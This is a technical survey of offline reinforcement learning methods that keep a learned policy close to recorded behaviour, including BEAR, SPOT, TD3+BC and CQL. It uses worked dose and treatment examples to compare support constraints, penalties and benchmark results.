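Suppose doctors prescribe treatment B in daily doses that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 mg and a standard deviation of 10 mg. The probability of any exact dose is zero, so β(a|s) is now a density, a probability per milligram. It is about 0.040 per mg at 40 mg and 0.005 per mg at 60 mg.

The value of a density depends on the units, since 0.040 per mg is the same as 40 per gram. A threshold of 0.005 per mg allows doses from about 20 to 60 mg. Recording the doses in grams but keeping the number 0.005 would allow doses up to 82 mg, more than four standard deviations above the mean. The effect multiplies with each added dimension, so for a robot with six joints, doubling the unit of torque makes every density 64 times as large.

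The probability ratio π(a|s)/β(a|s) does not have this problem, because both densities change together. But a limit on the ratio rules out a policy that always gives the same dose, because all its probability lies at one point, where its density is infinite. Even a policy that spreads its doses evenly over a 1 mg range around 45 mg has a ratio of about 28 there.

The program also has to estimate the density, usually from a record with only one action per state. It fits a smooth curve across similar states, and the assumed shape of that curve determines which actions count as supported. If half the doctors give 20 mg and half give 60 mg, a fitted normal distribution peaks at 40 mg, even though no doctor gave that dose.

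### The trade-off in BEAR's theory

BEAR's theory considers the set of policies that never take an action with a density (or probability) below ε:

Π_ε = { π : π(a|s) = 0 whenever β(a|s) < ε }.

Like BCQ, BEAR does not limit the probabilities of the other actions. Kumar and colleagues argue that this is better than keeping π close to β, which would make the policy nearly random too if the recorded decisions were nearly random.

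For treatments A, B and C, a threshold of 0.1 excludes C, so the program always prescribes B, as BCQ did. But if doctors used twenty treatments equally often, each would have a probability of 0.05, and the threshold would exclude them all. BCQ avoids this by comparing each action's probability with that of the most common action.

Kumar and colleagues bound the average gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value. As the number of updates grows, the gap is at most

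γ/(1 − γ)² · C(Π) · δ̄ + α(Π)/(1 − γ).

Here δ̄ is the average, over recorded states, of the largest new error that an allowed policy can meet in one update. (The proof in the appendix gives twice the first term.)

The suboptimality constant, α(Π), is the largest loss the limits can cause in a single Bellman update that uses the true optimal values. If C is worth 0.2, excluding it causes no loss. If C is worth 0.9, excluding it reduces the value of plan X from 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so α(Π) is at least 0.27. If such a loss could occur at every step, the total could reach 0.27/(1 − 0.9) = 2.7.

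The concentrability coefficient, C(Π), measures how far allowed policies can shift the mix of states away from the record. The factor c(k) is the largest by which any sequence of allowed policies can make a state more common after k steps than it is in the record. C(Π) is a weighted average of these factors. If one kind of patient makes up 1% of the record but could become 20% of patients under an allowed policy, the factor is at least 20. If an allowed policy can reach a state that the record lacks, the factor is infinite.

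Raising ε excludes more actions, which can increase α(Π) but tends to reduce C(Π). Kumar and colleagues illustrate this on a grid where the recorded agent mostly walks to the wrong corner. Unrestricted learning spread large errors from the rarely visited squares to the rest. Evaluating only the recorded policy reduced the errors but did not produce a route to the goal. An intermediate ε kept most of the error in the rarely visited squares and still allowed a good route.

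A second theorem bounds the concentrability coefficient for a threshold:

C(Π_ε) ≤ C(β) · ( 1 + γ(1 − ε) / ((1 − γ) f(ε)) ),

where f(ε) is the smallest share of the record that belongs to any state an allowed policy can reach. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and f(ε) = 0.001, the factor in brackets is about 89,000. A simpler argument gives a much better bound. No state can have a probability above 1, and every reachable state has a share of at least 0.001, so no factor c(k) needs to exceed 1,000.

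The proof also requires the total variation between π and β to be at most 1 − ε. This bound holds for a list of treatments but not for doses. A policy that always gives 45 mg has a total variation of 1 from any smooth distribution of doses, even if doses near 45 mg are common. The theorem therefore does not cover the continuous actions BEAR was designed for, though the trade-off it describes is still plausible.

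The argument for ignoring probabilities above the threshold is also incomplete. An action that just passes the threshold has fewer records than a common one, so its estimate is still much less reliable, although Kumar and colleagues expect a flexible neural network to have similar errors on all supported actions. They tried to even out the errors by giving rare actions more weight in training, which in theory reduces the error, but saw little benefit.

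*Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that updates the policy in steps of limited size while keeping it within β's support. Without estimation or sampling errors, every step is guaranteed to improve the policy until it is the best one within that support.

### How BEAR compares actions

BEAR does not calculate β(a|s) for each action it considers. It compares a few actions sampled from the policy with a few sampled from a model of β, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

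MMD² = average k(x,x′) + average k(y,y′) − 2 · average k(x,y).

The x are actions from the policy and the y are actions from the model. The kernel k measures the similarity of two actions. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The discrepancy is small when actions from the two groups are about as similar to each other as actions within each group.

The program trains the policy to maximise Q̂ while keeping the MMD, averaged over states, at or below 0.05. It multiplies the MMD by a weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the objective. The weight rises when the average MMD is above 0.05 and falls when it is below. The user therefore doesn't have to choose a fixed weight, but the policy may exceed the limit during training, and small MMDs in some states can offset a large one in another.

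BEAR also trains several Q-networks and uses the lowest of their estimates to improve the policy. It computes training targets and makes its final choice of action much as BCQ does, except that the candidate actions come from the trained policy.

### Whether the discrepancy enforces support

With unlimited samples and a suitable kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A limit on the exact MMD would therefore be another limit on the distance between π and β. Kumar and colleagues argue that an MMD estimated from only a few samples does not capture the shape of a distribution, and so mainly compares supports.

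The BEAR paper's evidence comes from simulations with normal distributions. With up to about ten samples, the MMD between a normal distribution and a uniform one over roughly the same range was slightly lower than the MMD between two samples from the normal distribution. Widening the uniform distribution raised the MMD. The simulations show that a small-sample MMD can stay low when two distributions differ in shape, but they did not include a distribution with a gap in the middle.

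The dose example shows why a gap matters. The table gives the exact MMD² for policies that always give a single fixed dose, using the kernel k = exp(−d²/(2 · 40²)), where d is the difference between two doses in milligrams.

| Doctors' doses | Policy | Supported by the record? | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 40 mg, standard deviation 10 mg | always 40 mg | yes | 0.003 |
| Same | always 60 mg | yes, at ε = 0.005 per mg | 0.22 |
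| Half 20 mg, half 60 mg | always 20 mg | yes | 0.20 |
| Same | always 40 mg | no | 0.04 |

In the first case, two supported doses have very different discrepancies because the MMD is lower for typical doses. In the second, the dose nobody gave has the lower discrepancy. Using fewer samples raises both discrepancies in each pair by the same amount on average, so it does not change their order.

The result depends on the kernel. A Laplacian kernel, exp(−d/σ), gives 20 mg the lower discrepancy in the second case, and Kumar and colleagues found that this kernel worked well in all their tests. But if σ is much larger than the gap, the two discrepancies are nearly equal. Kumar and colleagues used values of σ from 10 to 20, which are large for actions that mostly lie between −1 and 1. They also drew the comparison actions from a model with a single peak, which cannot represent a gap.

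### Results for BEAR

Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on simulated robots, using a million steps recorded from a random, partly trained or fully trained policy. On data from partly trained policies, BEAR clearly outperformed BCQ and TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. BCQ often did little better than imitation. On random data, TD3 often did well without any limits, while BCQ did poorly. On data from fully trained policies, BEAR matched the recorded policy.

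Replacing the MMD with KL divergence made the Q-values diverge in two of three environments, and even a carefully tuned KL limit did worse than the MMD. Using four samples worked slightly better than ten. This fits the idea that a small sample gives the policy more freedom, but it does not show that the policy stays within the support. BEAR's performance also sometimes fell during long training runs.

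Later comparisons were much less favourable to BEAR. Many of them used D4RL, a 2020 set of offline datasets and simulated control tasks on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. In 2025, Mao and colleagues reported total scores across 15 locomotion datasets of 581.7 for BEAR and 968.0 for BCQ. On data from a partly trained two-legged walker, BEAR scored −0.2 and BCQ 71.8.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained several methods at different constraint strengths and estimated β's density at the actions each policy chose. BEAR's policies stayed within only a loose limit and performed poorly. This is more direct evidence against the sampled MMD than the scores are, although the researchers estimated density with the same kind of model that their own method relies on.

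### Using the density directly

The method that Wu and colleagues propose, SPOT, trains a variational autoencoder to estimate log β and uses this estimate to train the policy. They begin with a strict rule: log β(π(s)|s) must exceed log ε in every state, where π(s) is the one action the policy takes in s. Enforcing this separately in infinitely many states is impractical, so they limit the average over states and then turn that limit into a penalty. The policy maximises the average of

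Q̂(s, π(s)) + λ · log β(π(s)|s).

These changes make the rule much less strict. Averaging over states allows the policy to choose an unsupported action in one state if it chooses very common actions in others. Even among well-supported actions, the penalty favours the more common ones. If β is a normal distribution, log β falls with the squared distance from the mean, so the penalty pulls the policy towards the mean dose. Changing the units of the dose adds a constant to log β, so it does not affect the policy's choice.

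The three treatments show how a penalty differs from a threshold. C scores best when λ is below about 0.15, and A scores best when λ is larger. No value of λ makes the program choose B, the best treatment, because whenever λ is small enough for B to beat A, C's high estimate outweighs its low probability.

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, remove the preference for common actions. Their method, OSC, maximises the average of

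Q̂(s,a) + λ · 1[ log β(a|s) > log ε ],

where the bracketed term is 1 for a supported action and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.1, A and B both receive the bonus λ and C does not. The program then chooses B whenever λ is above 0.3. This is still a penalty, so if C's estimate were 9, λ would have to exceed 8.4.

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on a grid with a single correct path, where the recorded agent became less likely to take the correct action as it approached the goal. A method with a KL penalty also became less likely to take it. SPOT chose correctly at first, then switched to the more common wrong action.

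Training with the jump at the threshold is hard because a small error in the estimated density can add or remove the whole bonus. OSC therefore replaces the jump with a steep but smooth curve. But the curve is almost flat far below the threshold, so training hardly pulls back a policy that has moved well outside the support. OSC estimates density with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic actions by removing the noise in steps. When the researchers used a variational autoencoder instead, OSC lost much of its advantage.

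On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, SPOT scored a total of 773.0 and OSC scored 818.2. On six AntMaze datasets, where a four-legged robot must combine parts of recorded routes to cross a maze, they scored 359.6 and 374.3. Both AntMaze scores are below the 392.4 that Wu and colleagues report for IQL, a method that learns its Q-values only from recorded actions. Wu and colleagues chose SPOT's λ by trying up to ten values in the simulator, which they acknowledge is impractical in most real applications.

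### Neighbourhoods of recorded actions

A support constraint can be too strict if the density estimate is too low for a good action. It may also be unnecessary for actions just outside the support. If many patients received 60 mg, a network may well estimate the value of 61 mg accurately. In their 2025 paper, Mao and colleagues allow such actions without estimating β at all. Their neighbourhood constraint permits any action within a distance ε of an action recorded in the same state:

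C_N(s) = { ã : ‖ã − a‖ ≤ ε for some recorded pair (s,a) }.

They prove that with enough records this set approximates the support of β. With probability at least 1 − δ, no point of either set is further than ε from the other if the number of records in the state is at least

n ≥ ( log N(S, ε/2) + log(1/δ) ) / ( C₀(ε/2)^d ).

Here d is the number of dimensions of the action, and N(S, ε/2) is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the support. The constant C₀ is smaller if some part of the support is very thinly recorded. For doses spread evenly over a range of length 1, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 106 records are enough. For a robot with six joints, each with a range of length 1, the requirement exceeds 64 million. These records must all come from the same state, but a typical robot dataset has one action per state, so in practice the method depends on how well its networks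 generalise between states.

A second result bounds how much the estimated Q-value can change within a neighbourhood. For very wide networks, the difference between Q̂(s,ã) and Q̂(s,a) is at most a constant times √(m · ε) + 2ε, where m is the length of the shorter state-action vector. The bound prevents the estimate from rising without limit near a recorded action, but it does not show that the estimate is correct. If doses above 60 mg are toxic, a network can still give a smooth but completely wrong estimate for 65 mg.

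The method, ANQ, uses a smaller radius around better recorded actions. The radius is ε · exp(−αA(s,a)), where A(s,a) is the action's estimated advantage, its value minus the value of the state. With α = 1 and ε = 10 mg, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a radius of 3.7 mg, and one with an advantage of −1 gets 27 mg. Mao and colleagues reason that expert actions tend to lie close together and need little change, while a wider search around poor actions may find better ones. The wider search also relies more on extrapolation.

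To find these better actions, ANQ trains a network to shift each recorded action towards higher Q̂, with a penalty on the size of the shift. It uses the values of the shifted actions in its targets, then trains the final policy to imitate those actions, giving more weight to the better ones. Because ANQ penalizes large shifts instead of forbidding them, the radius is not a strict limit. As the researchers weakened the penalty, the added extrapolation first improved performance but then brought back the original problem. Performance fell, and in some runs the Q-values diverged.

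ANQ scored 441.6 on AntMaze, well above IQL and SPOT. Its lead generally grew when the researchers mixed more random data into expert records or removed transitions from the AntMaze datasets. β is hard to estimate under these conditions, so the results support the case for not modeling it.

### The convex hull of the data

In *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025) trust the network in a much larger region, which includes the dataset's convex hull and all points within a distance r of it, where r can be as large as the hull's diameter. The hull contains every weighted average of the recorded state-action pairs. If some patients in a state received 20 mg and others 60 mg, the hull also contains 40 mg for that state, even though nobody received it.

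They give two reasons for treating this region as safe. First, for very wide networks, the difference between Q̂ at any point in the region and Q̂ at the nearest recorded pair is bounded. Second, a continuous Q-function is uniformly continuous there, so sufficiently small changes in the action cause only small changes in its estimated value. But both properties hold on any closed and bounded region, including a much larger one, so they do not explain why the hull is the right boundary. If 20 mg and 60 mg suit two kinds of patient that the record does not distinguish, 40 mg, which lies inside the hull, may suit neither.

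In practice, their method, SQOG, adds random noise to each recorded action instead of calculating the hull, and trains the altered action's Q-value towards the original's. Yao and colleagues prove that this update moves a wrong estimate closer to the truth if the recorded action's estimate is accurate and the two actions' true values are close. SQOG also penalises the policy for moving away from recorded actions, as TD3+BC does.

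One test compared estimated Q-values with actual returns in two common states of a simulated double pendulum with a one-dimensional action. In both states, the best action lay outside the recorded ones. TD3+BC misjudged the values of actions there, while SQOG estimated most of them accurately. On 12 locomotion datasets, SQOG averaged 70.7 and TD3+BC 58.2, with about the same training time.

The table compares methods on the same nine locomotion datasets. The data come from partly trained policies and from mixtures of partly trained and expert policies. An expert policy would score a total of about 900 across all nine.

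| Method | How it limits or guides the choice of actions | Locomotion, nine datasets | AntMaze, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR | sampled MMD | 308.8 | 142.0 |
| BCQ | proposals from a generative model | 647.9 | 142.8 |
| SPOT | penalty on low log density | 773.0 | 359.6 |
| SQOG | smoothing of Q-values near the data, plus imitation | 789.1 | – |
| ANQ | distance from recorded actions | 808.2 | 441.6 |
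| OSC | bonus for density above a threshold | 818.2 | 374.3 |

The AntMaze results for BEAR and BCQ come from an earlier version of the datasets that contained errors. The small differences between the four best locomotion totals are weak evidence of which kind of limit is best, because the researchers ran and tuned their own methods separately, and the standard deviations they report for SPOT and OSC are about 30 and 21 points.

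### Flow models

More recent work tries to make support constraints accurate by modelling β better. In *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Park and colleagues (2026) compared several models on two-dimensional actions with four separate peaks. A normal distribution peaked in the empty space between them. A variational autoencoder found all four peaks but also produced actions between them. A diffusion model with 50 steps produced realistic actions, but the usual estimate of its density hardly separated the peaks. This raises doubts about OSC's threshold, which relies on that kind of estimate.

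A flow model did well at both tasks. It starts with random noise z and moves it along a learned path until it becomes an action. Because the path is reversible, the program can also calculate the density of an action:

log β̂(a|s) = log p₀(z) − ∫₀¹ div v(a_u; s, u) du,

where p₀ is the density of the noise and v is the velocity at each point a_u along the path. The divergence, div v, measures how quickly nearby paths spread apart. Where they spread, the same probability covers a larger area, so the density falls. The formula is exact for the fitted model, apart from small errors in computing the integral, but the model may still differ from the true β.

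Chae and colleagues use this density to lower the estimated values of unsupported actions. Each action the policy chooses gets the weight

w(s,a) = max(0, 1 − β̂(a|s)/ε),

and training lowers Q̂(s,a) in proportion to that weight. An action at or above the threshold has a weight of 0, so its Q-value is unaffected, while an action with half the threshold density has a weight of 0.5. One way they set ε is to use the lowest density that the model gives to any recorded action. This threshold changes automatically with the units, but a single odd record can make it very low.

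Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) enforce the support constraint in *LASER* by restricting the noise fed to a flow model. They train the flow model to imitate β, then train a second policy to choose noise within the range the flow model normally receives. The resulting actions stay within β's support as long as the flow model produces only supported actions. The researchers chose this approach because they consider KL divergence too restrictive and the MMD not restrictive enough.

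Staying within the support was not sufficient in a simple navigation task. The policy settled on a false peak in the Q-values and moved agents into a wall. Adding a reward for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices, improved the Q-values and led the agents around the wall.

The entropy reward brings back some of the preference for common actions. For a given state and fixed Q-values, the best noise distribution has a density proportional to exp(Q̂/α), where α is the weight on entropy. If the flow model reproduces β exactly from uniform noise, the density of the resulting actions is proportional to β(a|s) · exp(Q̂(s,a)/α). A penalty of α times KL(π‖β) leads to the same policy, so in that case LASER differs from a KL penalty only in how it represents and trains the policy.

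Zhang and colleagues tested LASER on 40 tasks from OGBench, a newer offline benchmark, using the same method-specific settings throughout. They report that it outperformed the other methods they tested, including some tuned separately for each task.

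## TD3+BC, CQL and penalties in place of limits

Several methods for continuous actions began with a strict limit but ended up using a penalty, because a penalty is easier to train. TD3+BC and conservative Q-learning (CQL) use a penalty from the start, so they allow every action but discourage departures from the recorded data. In TD3+BC, the penalty grows with the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. CQL lowers the estimated values of actions that the policy chooses more often than the behaviour policy did.

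### TD3+BC

TD3 trains one network to choose a single action π(s) in each state and two others to estimate its value, and it uses the lower estimate in its training targets. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a behavioural cloning (BC) term to the policy's objective. The policy now maximises the average, over recorded pairs (s,a), of

λ · Q̂(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

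The first term moves the policy towards actions with high estimates. The second is the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, and it pulls the policy back towards the record. The weight λ sets the balance between them:

λ = α / (average of |Q̂(s,a)| over the recorded pairs).

If actions range from −1 to 1, the squared distance is at most 4, but the size of Q̂ depends on the units of the reward. Dividing by the average size of Q̂ keeps the balance the same when all rewards double. Fujimoto and Gu used α = 2.5 throughout. They also rescaled each state feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which helped on many tasks.

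Suppose doses of treatment B run from 0 to 80 mg, coded as −1 to 1, and the doctors' doses again average 40 mg with a standard deviation of 10 mg. If the average |Q̂| is 0.5, λ is 5. If Q̂ rises by 0.1 for every extra 40 mg, the objective is highest at 50 mg. If the network wrongly estimates a rise of 0.4, the objective is highest at 80 mg, four standard deviations above the doctors' mean. If half the doctors instead gave 20 mg and half gave 60 mg, the penalty would be smallest at 40 mg, even though no doctor gave that dose.

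The scaling also has a weakness in that adding 10 to every Q-value lowers λ from 5 to 0.24 and moves the chosen dose from 50 mg to about 40.5 mg, even though the best dose hasn't changed.

On 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, TD3+BC scored a total of 979.3, compared with 764.3 for CQL and 595.3 for plain behavior cloning. Fisher-BRC, a more complicated method that needs a generative model, scored 974.6. Training for a million steps took 39 minutes with TD3+BC and 4 hours 11 minutes with CQL, largely because CQL evaluates Q̂ at many sampled actions. Fujimoto and Gu ran CQL with its developers' own code, which gives lower scores than the CQL paper reports, so TD3+BC's actual lead over CQL may be smaller.

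Performance hardly differed between α = 2 and α = 3 but fell on some tasks at α = 1 and α = 4. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) points out that this single setting must both stop overestimates from spreading and leave room to improve on the data. Fujimoto and Gu also found that every offline method they examined, including their own, produced policies that did far worse in some episodes than on average. TD3 trained online did not have this problem.

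### Why a penalty is not a limit

The three treatments show the difference most clearly with a penalty based on KL divergence. Suppose the program maximises

Σ π(a|s) · Q̂(s,a) − w · KL(π‖β),

where w is the weight of the penalty. As with LASER, the best policy is proportional to β(a|s) · exp(Q̂(s,a)/w). For treatments A, B and C, it gives the following policies:

| w | A | B | C | π/β for C | Value if C is worth 0.2 | Value if C is worth 0.9 |
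|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 1.4 | 0.505 | 0.555 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.497 | 0.567 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 0.453 | 0.628 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 13.3 | 0.317 | 0.782 |

If C is worth 0.2, no weight gives a better policy than the doctors', which is worth 0.51. C has the highest estimate, so its probability always rises by a larger factor than B's. RBI reached 0.515 because its upper limit held C to the same factor as B.

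The penalty does imply a maximum ratio, exp(R/w), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest estimates in the state. With w = 0.2 and estimates between 0.5 and 0.9, the maximum is 7.4. But the maximum depends on the same estimates that the penalty is supposed to guard against. If C's estimate were 9, the program would prescribe C to almost everyone.

Very rare actions can gain the most, as they can under a limit on KL divergence. Raising an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.2, with the other actions keeping their proportions, makes it 200 times as likely but adds only about 0.88 nats to KL(π‖β) (a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural). With w = 0.2, an overestimate that puts the action's value 1.1 above all the others is enough to cause this. A ratio limit of 2 would keep the action's probability at or below 0.002.

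### Which penalty, and where to apply it

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied which parts of these methods mattered. They built a framework, BRAC (behavior regularized actor critic), to vary one design choice at a time, and tested it on four simulated robots with five datasets each.

Policy regularisation subtracts the penalty only when training the policy, as TD3+BC does. A value penalty also subtracts it from the Bellman targets, so a plan loses value if it leads to states where the policy departs from the record. With a KL weight of 0.2, plan X gets a value of 0.56 under policy regularisation and 0.52 under a value penalty. With both methods, the program correctly chooses plan Y if Y is worth 0.70. If Y is worth 0.50, the program wrongly chooses X, which is really worth 0.41 when followed by the new policy.

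Wu and colleagues found the value penalty slightly better in most cases, but slightly more sensitive to its settings. *FOCAL* (2020), which applied both versions to learning across several tasks, found that the value penalty needed extremely large weights on complex tasks, which produced large negative Q-values and unstable training. Policy regularisation can also be unstable. *BRAC+* (2021) proves that Q-values can diverge under it.

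The choice of distance mattered less than the BEAR paper suggested. Wu and colleagues compared MMD, two ways of computing KL divergence, and Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. None was consistently best. They also found that BEAR's policy almost never satisfied its MMD limit. The weight on the MMD rose throughout training, so BEAR was in effect using a large penalty. A fixed weight did slightly better.

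Tuning mattered most. For each version, the researchers tried six learning rates and five penalty strengths, and chose the best by running the policies in the simulator. KL divergence would have looked worse than it was if it had been run with the settings tuned for MMD. The learned Q-values were a poor guide to performance, so a user without a simulator could not rely on them to choose the penalty strength.

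Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, examined the details around the penalty. Their method, ReBRAC, extends TD3+BC with a value penalty that has its own weight, an extra network layer, and layer normalisation, which keeps the outputs of each layer at a steady scale. It also uses larger training batches on the locomotion tasks and a higher discount factor on AntMaze. The researchers then removed these parts one at a time:

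| Version | Average D4RL score |
|---|---|
| TD3+BC, tuned | 58.3 |
| ReBRAC | 72.2 |
| ReBRAC without the value penalty | 71.5 |
| ReBRAC without the extra layer | 61.9 |
| ReBRAC without layer normalisation | 38.0 |
| ReBRAC without the policy penalty | 11.4 |

The policy penalty is essential, but the improvement over TD3+BC came mainly from the network and training details. No single addition was enough; for example, adding only layer normalisation to TD3+BC gave a score of 60.2. On AntMaze, leaving the discount factor at 0.99 instead of raising it to 0.999 reduced the score from 75.3 to 21.0. The higher factor lets errors build up over more steps, but it also lets the reward at the goal affect value estimates for earlier steps along the route.

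### Conservative Q-learning

CQL changes the value estimates and places no separate constraint on the policy. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train Q̂ to minimise

α · (average Q̂ of the policy's actions − average Q̂ of the recorded actions) + ½ · average (Q̂ − target)².

The last term is ordinary Q-learning. The first lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of actions in the record. If the program stores a separate value for every state and action, one update gives

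Q̂(s,a) = target − α · (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1).

Suppose the policy always prescribes C, and α = 0.05. The ratio for C is 20, so its estimate falls by 0.95, from 0.9 to −0.05. The ratios for A and B are 0, so their estimates rise by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.65. B now ranks first, as it should. But if the policy switched completely to B, the next update would lower B's estimate to 0.45 and raise C's to 0.95, so the policy has to change gradually.

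CQL usually lowers values under a distribution proportional to exp(Q̂), which gives more weight to actions with higher estimates. It needs no model of β, because the recorded actions supply the second average. Kumar and colleagues say it adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm.

Although CQL has no explicit policy constraint, its effect on the policy is that of a penalty. Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest CQL value also maximises its estimated return minus a multiple of

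Σ π(a|s) · (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1) = Σ (π(a|s) − β(a|s))² / β(a|s).

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this sum as the Pearson χ² divergence. The terms of the sum also determine the variance of RBI's improvement penalty. CQL therefore penalizes a quantity that RBI keeps within a fixed bound.

For small changes, the χ² divergence is about twice the KL divergence, so α = 0.1 is comparable to a KL weight of 0.2. The best policy for the three treatments is then (0.54, 0.32, 0.14), with a true value of 0.49. C's ratio is 2.8 instead of 5 because it grows linearly, not exponentially, with C's estimated advantage. Still, if C's estimate were 9, the program would prescribe C to every patient.

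### What CQL's lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues prove two different bounds. If training only lowers the values of the policy's actions and doesn't raise those of recorded actions, every Q̂(s,a) in a recorded state is at most the true Q-value, provided α is large enough. Full CQL gives up this guarantee to avoid underestimating so much. It guarantees only that the policy's average value in each recorded state is not too high:

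Σ π(a|s) · Q̂(s,a) ≤ V^π(s).

Individual estimates can exceed the truth. In the update above, CQL raised B to 0.65 although its true value is 0.6.

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if α exceeds a threshold, which rises with the sampling error and falls as the policy moves away from β. For π = β the χ² divergence is zero, so no value of α is large enough. CQL then leaves the estimated value of the doctors' policy at 0.545, above its true value of 0.51.

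This gap matters when CQL chooses the policy. Increasing α brings the chosen policy closer to β, which also makes the penalty smaller. With this record, the policy that maximises CQL's estimate has an estimated value of at least 0.545 and a true value below 0.51, whatever α is. Kumar and colleagues prove a bound for policies that change during training, but they state it without sampling error, which causes the overestimate here.

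Another theorem bounds how much worse the final policy can be than β. The bound shrinks as visits to each state increase and grows with the policy's distance from β. It is loose, since it allows some loss even when the policy equals β. The lower-bound proofs also cover linear models and some very wide networks, but Kumar and colleagues leave ordinary deep networks to future work.

The measurements are still encouraging. On three datasets for the hopping robot, CQL's average estimates were below the actual returns by 43.2, 10.9 and 7.5. The version of CQL that only lowers values underestimated by up to 157. BEAR overestimated on all three datasets, once by about 1,400, and taking the lowest estimate from several unconstrained Q-networks gave overestimates from thousands to trillions.

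CQL did about as well as earlier methods on data from a single policy and much better on mixed data. On a mixture of random and expert records for the two-legged walker, it scored 91.1, while no other method exceeded 2.7. But when Tarasov and colleagues compared methods that learn from camera images, CQL averaged 21.9, below plain behavior cloning at 30.3.

### One weight for uneven data

A single penalty weight is a problem if the recorded behaviour varies much more in some states than in others. Suppose a robot chooses among five moves. In a wide room, earlier robots made all five equally often, and the program estimates that the correct move is worth 1 more than each of the others. In a narrow hallway, earlier robots made the correct move 96% of the time and each of the others 1%, but the program wrongly estimates that one of the rare moves is worth 1 more than each of the others.

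With a KL weight of 0.23, the robot makes the correct move in the room 95% of the time, but it makes the overestimated move in the hallway 44% of the time. Raising the weight to 1 reduces that mistake to 3%, but also reduces the correct move in the room to 40%. A ratio limit of 2 also caps the correct move in the room at 40%. BCQ's threshold of 0.3 works in both places because it allows all five moves in the room and only the common one in the hallway.

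Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, call such data heteroskedastic. They built a maze in which the recorded agents moved steadily through the hallways but wandered in the rooms. CQL failed to reach the goal. So did AWR, which imitates recorded actions and gives better ones more weight. The researchers had tuned both methods by running them in the maze. With strong penalties, the trained agents copied the wandering and got stuck in the rooms. With weaker penalties, they hit the hallway walls.

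To measure the unevenness, Singh and colleagues take pairs of states that the new policy visits and average

( √(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)) )².

Here D(s) is the distance between π and β in state s, and μ(s) is that state's share of the record. They prove that a larger average requires a larger penalty weight to keep the guaranteed loss below a chosen level. The larger weight in turn reduces the policy's maximum possible improvement over β, even with the best weight chosen in advance.

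Their solution, CQL (ReDS), changes the weights that CQL gives to actions, using a second policy trained to find poor actions that are common in the record. It still lowers the values of actions outside β's support, but it barely penalises departures from β among supported actions. In the maze it succeeded 80% of the time. Singh and colleagues report that it also outperformed earlier penalty methods on Atari games, navigation and robot manipulation from images.

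They found that the D4RL datasets they examined were not heteroskedastic, which may help explain why penalties do well on them. Records from many drivers or doctors are likely to be more heteroskedastic. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found a related weakness in CQL, whose performance on mixtures of random and expert data fell as the share of random data grew.

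### Interpolating between kinds of constraint

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, treat support constraints, KL penalties and weighted cloning as settings of one formula. The policy maximises its estimated value plus α times its entropy, while the average log β(a|s) of its actions must stay at or above a threshold ε. The solution is

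π(a|s) proportional to β(a|s)^(λ/α) · exp(Q̂(s,a)/α),

where λ is the weight that enforces the threshold. With α = 0.2, the three treatments give:

| λ | Kind of constraint | A | B | C | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | support | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.296 |
| 0.2 | KL penalty | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.453 |
| 0.4 | between KL penalty and cloning | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.508 |
| 1 | close to weighted cloning | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.501 |

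At λ = 0, the formula excludes only actions that β never takes, so C's high estimate dominates. At high values of λ, the policy concentrates on the doctors' most common treatment instead of copying their mixture of treatments. BCQ does the same when its threshold is close to 1. As with SPOT, none of these settings makes B the main choice.

The training algorithm, ACPO, raises λ when the average log β(a|s) falls below ε and lowers it when the average is above ε. The user doesn't have to fix λ in advance, but the results depend on ε and on a fitted model of β. Han and colleagues apply the threshold to the average over all states, so the same λ still applies in both the room and the hallway. They report the best overall results on D4RL and consistent gains on a newer benchmark, NeoRL2.

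### Estimates beyond the recorded actions

As the example of the 80 mg dose shows, TD3+BC can fail when Q̂ keeps rising beyond the recorded actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) attributes such rises to the way common networks extrapolate. Far from their training data, these networks tend to continue in a straight line, so if Q̂ is rising at the edge of the data, it tends to keep rising beyond it.

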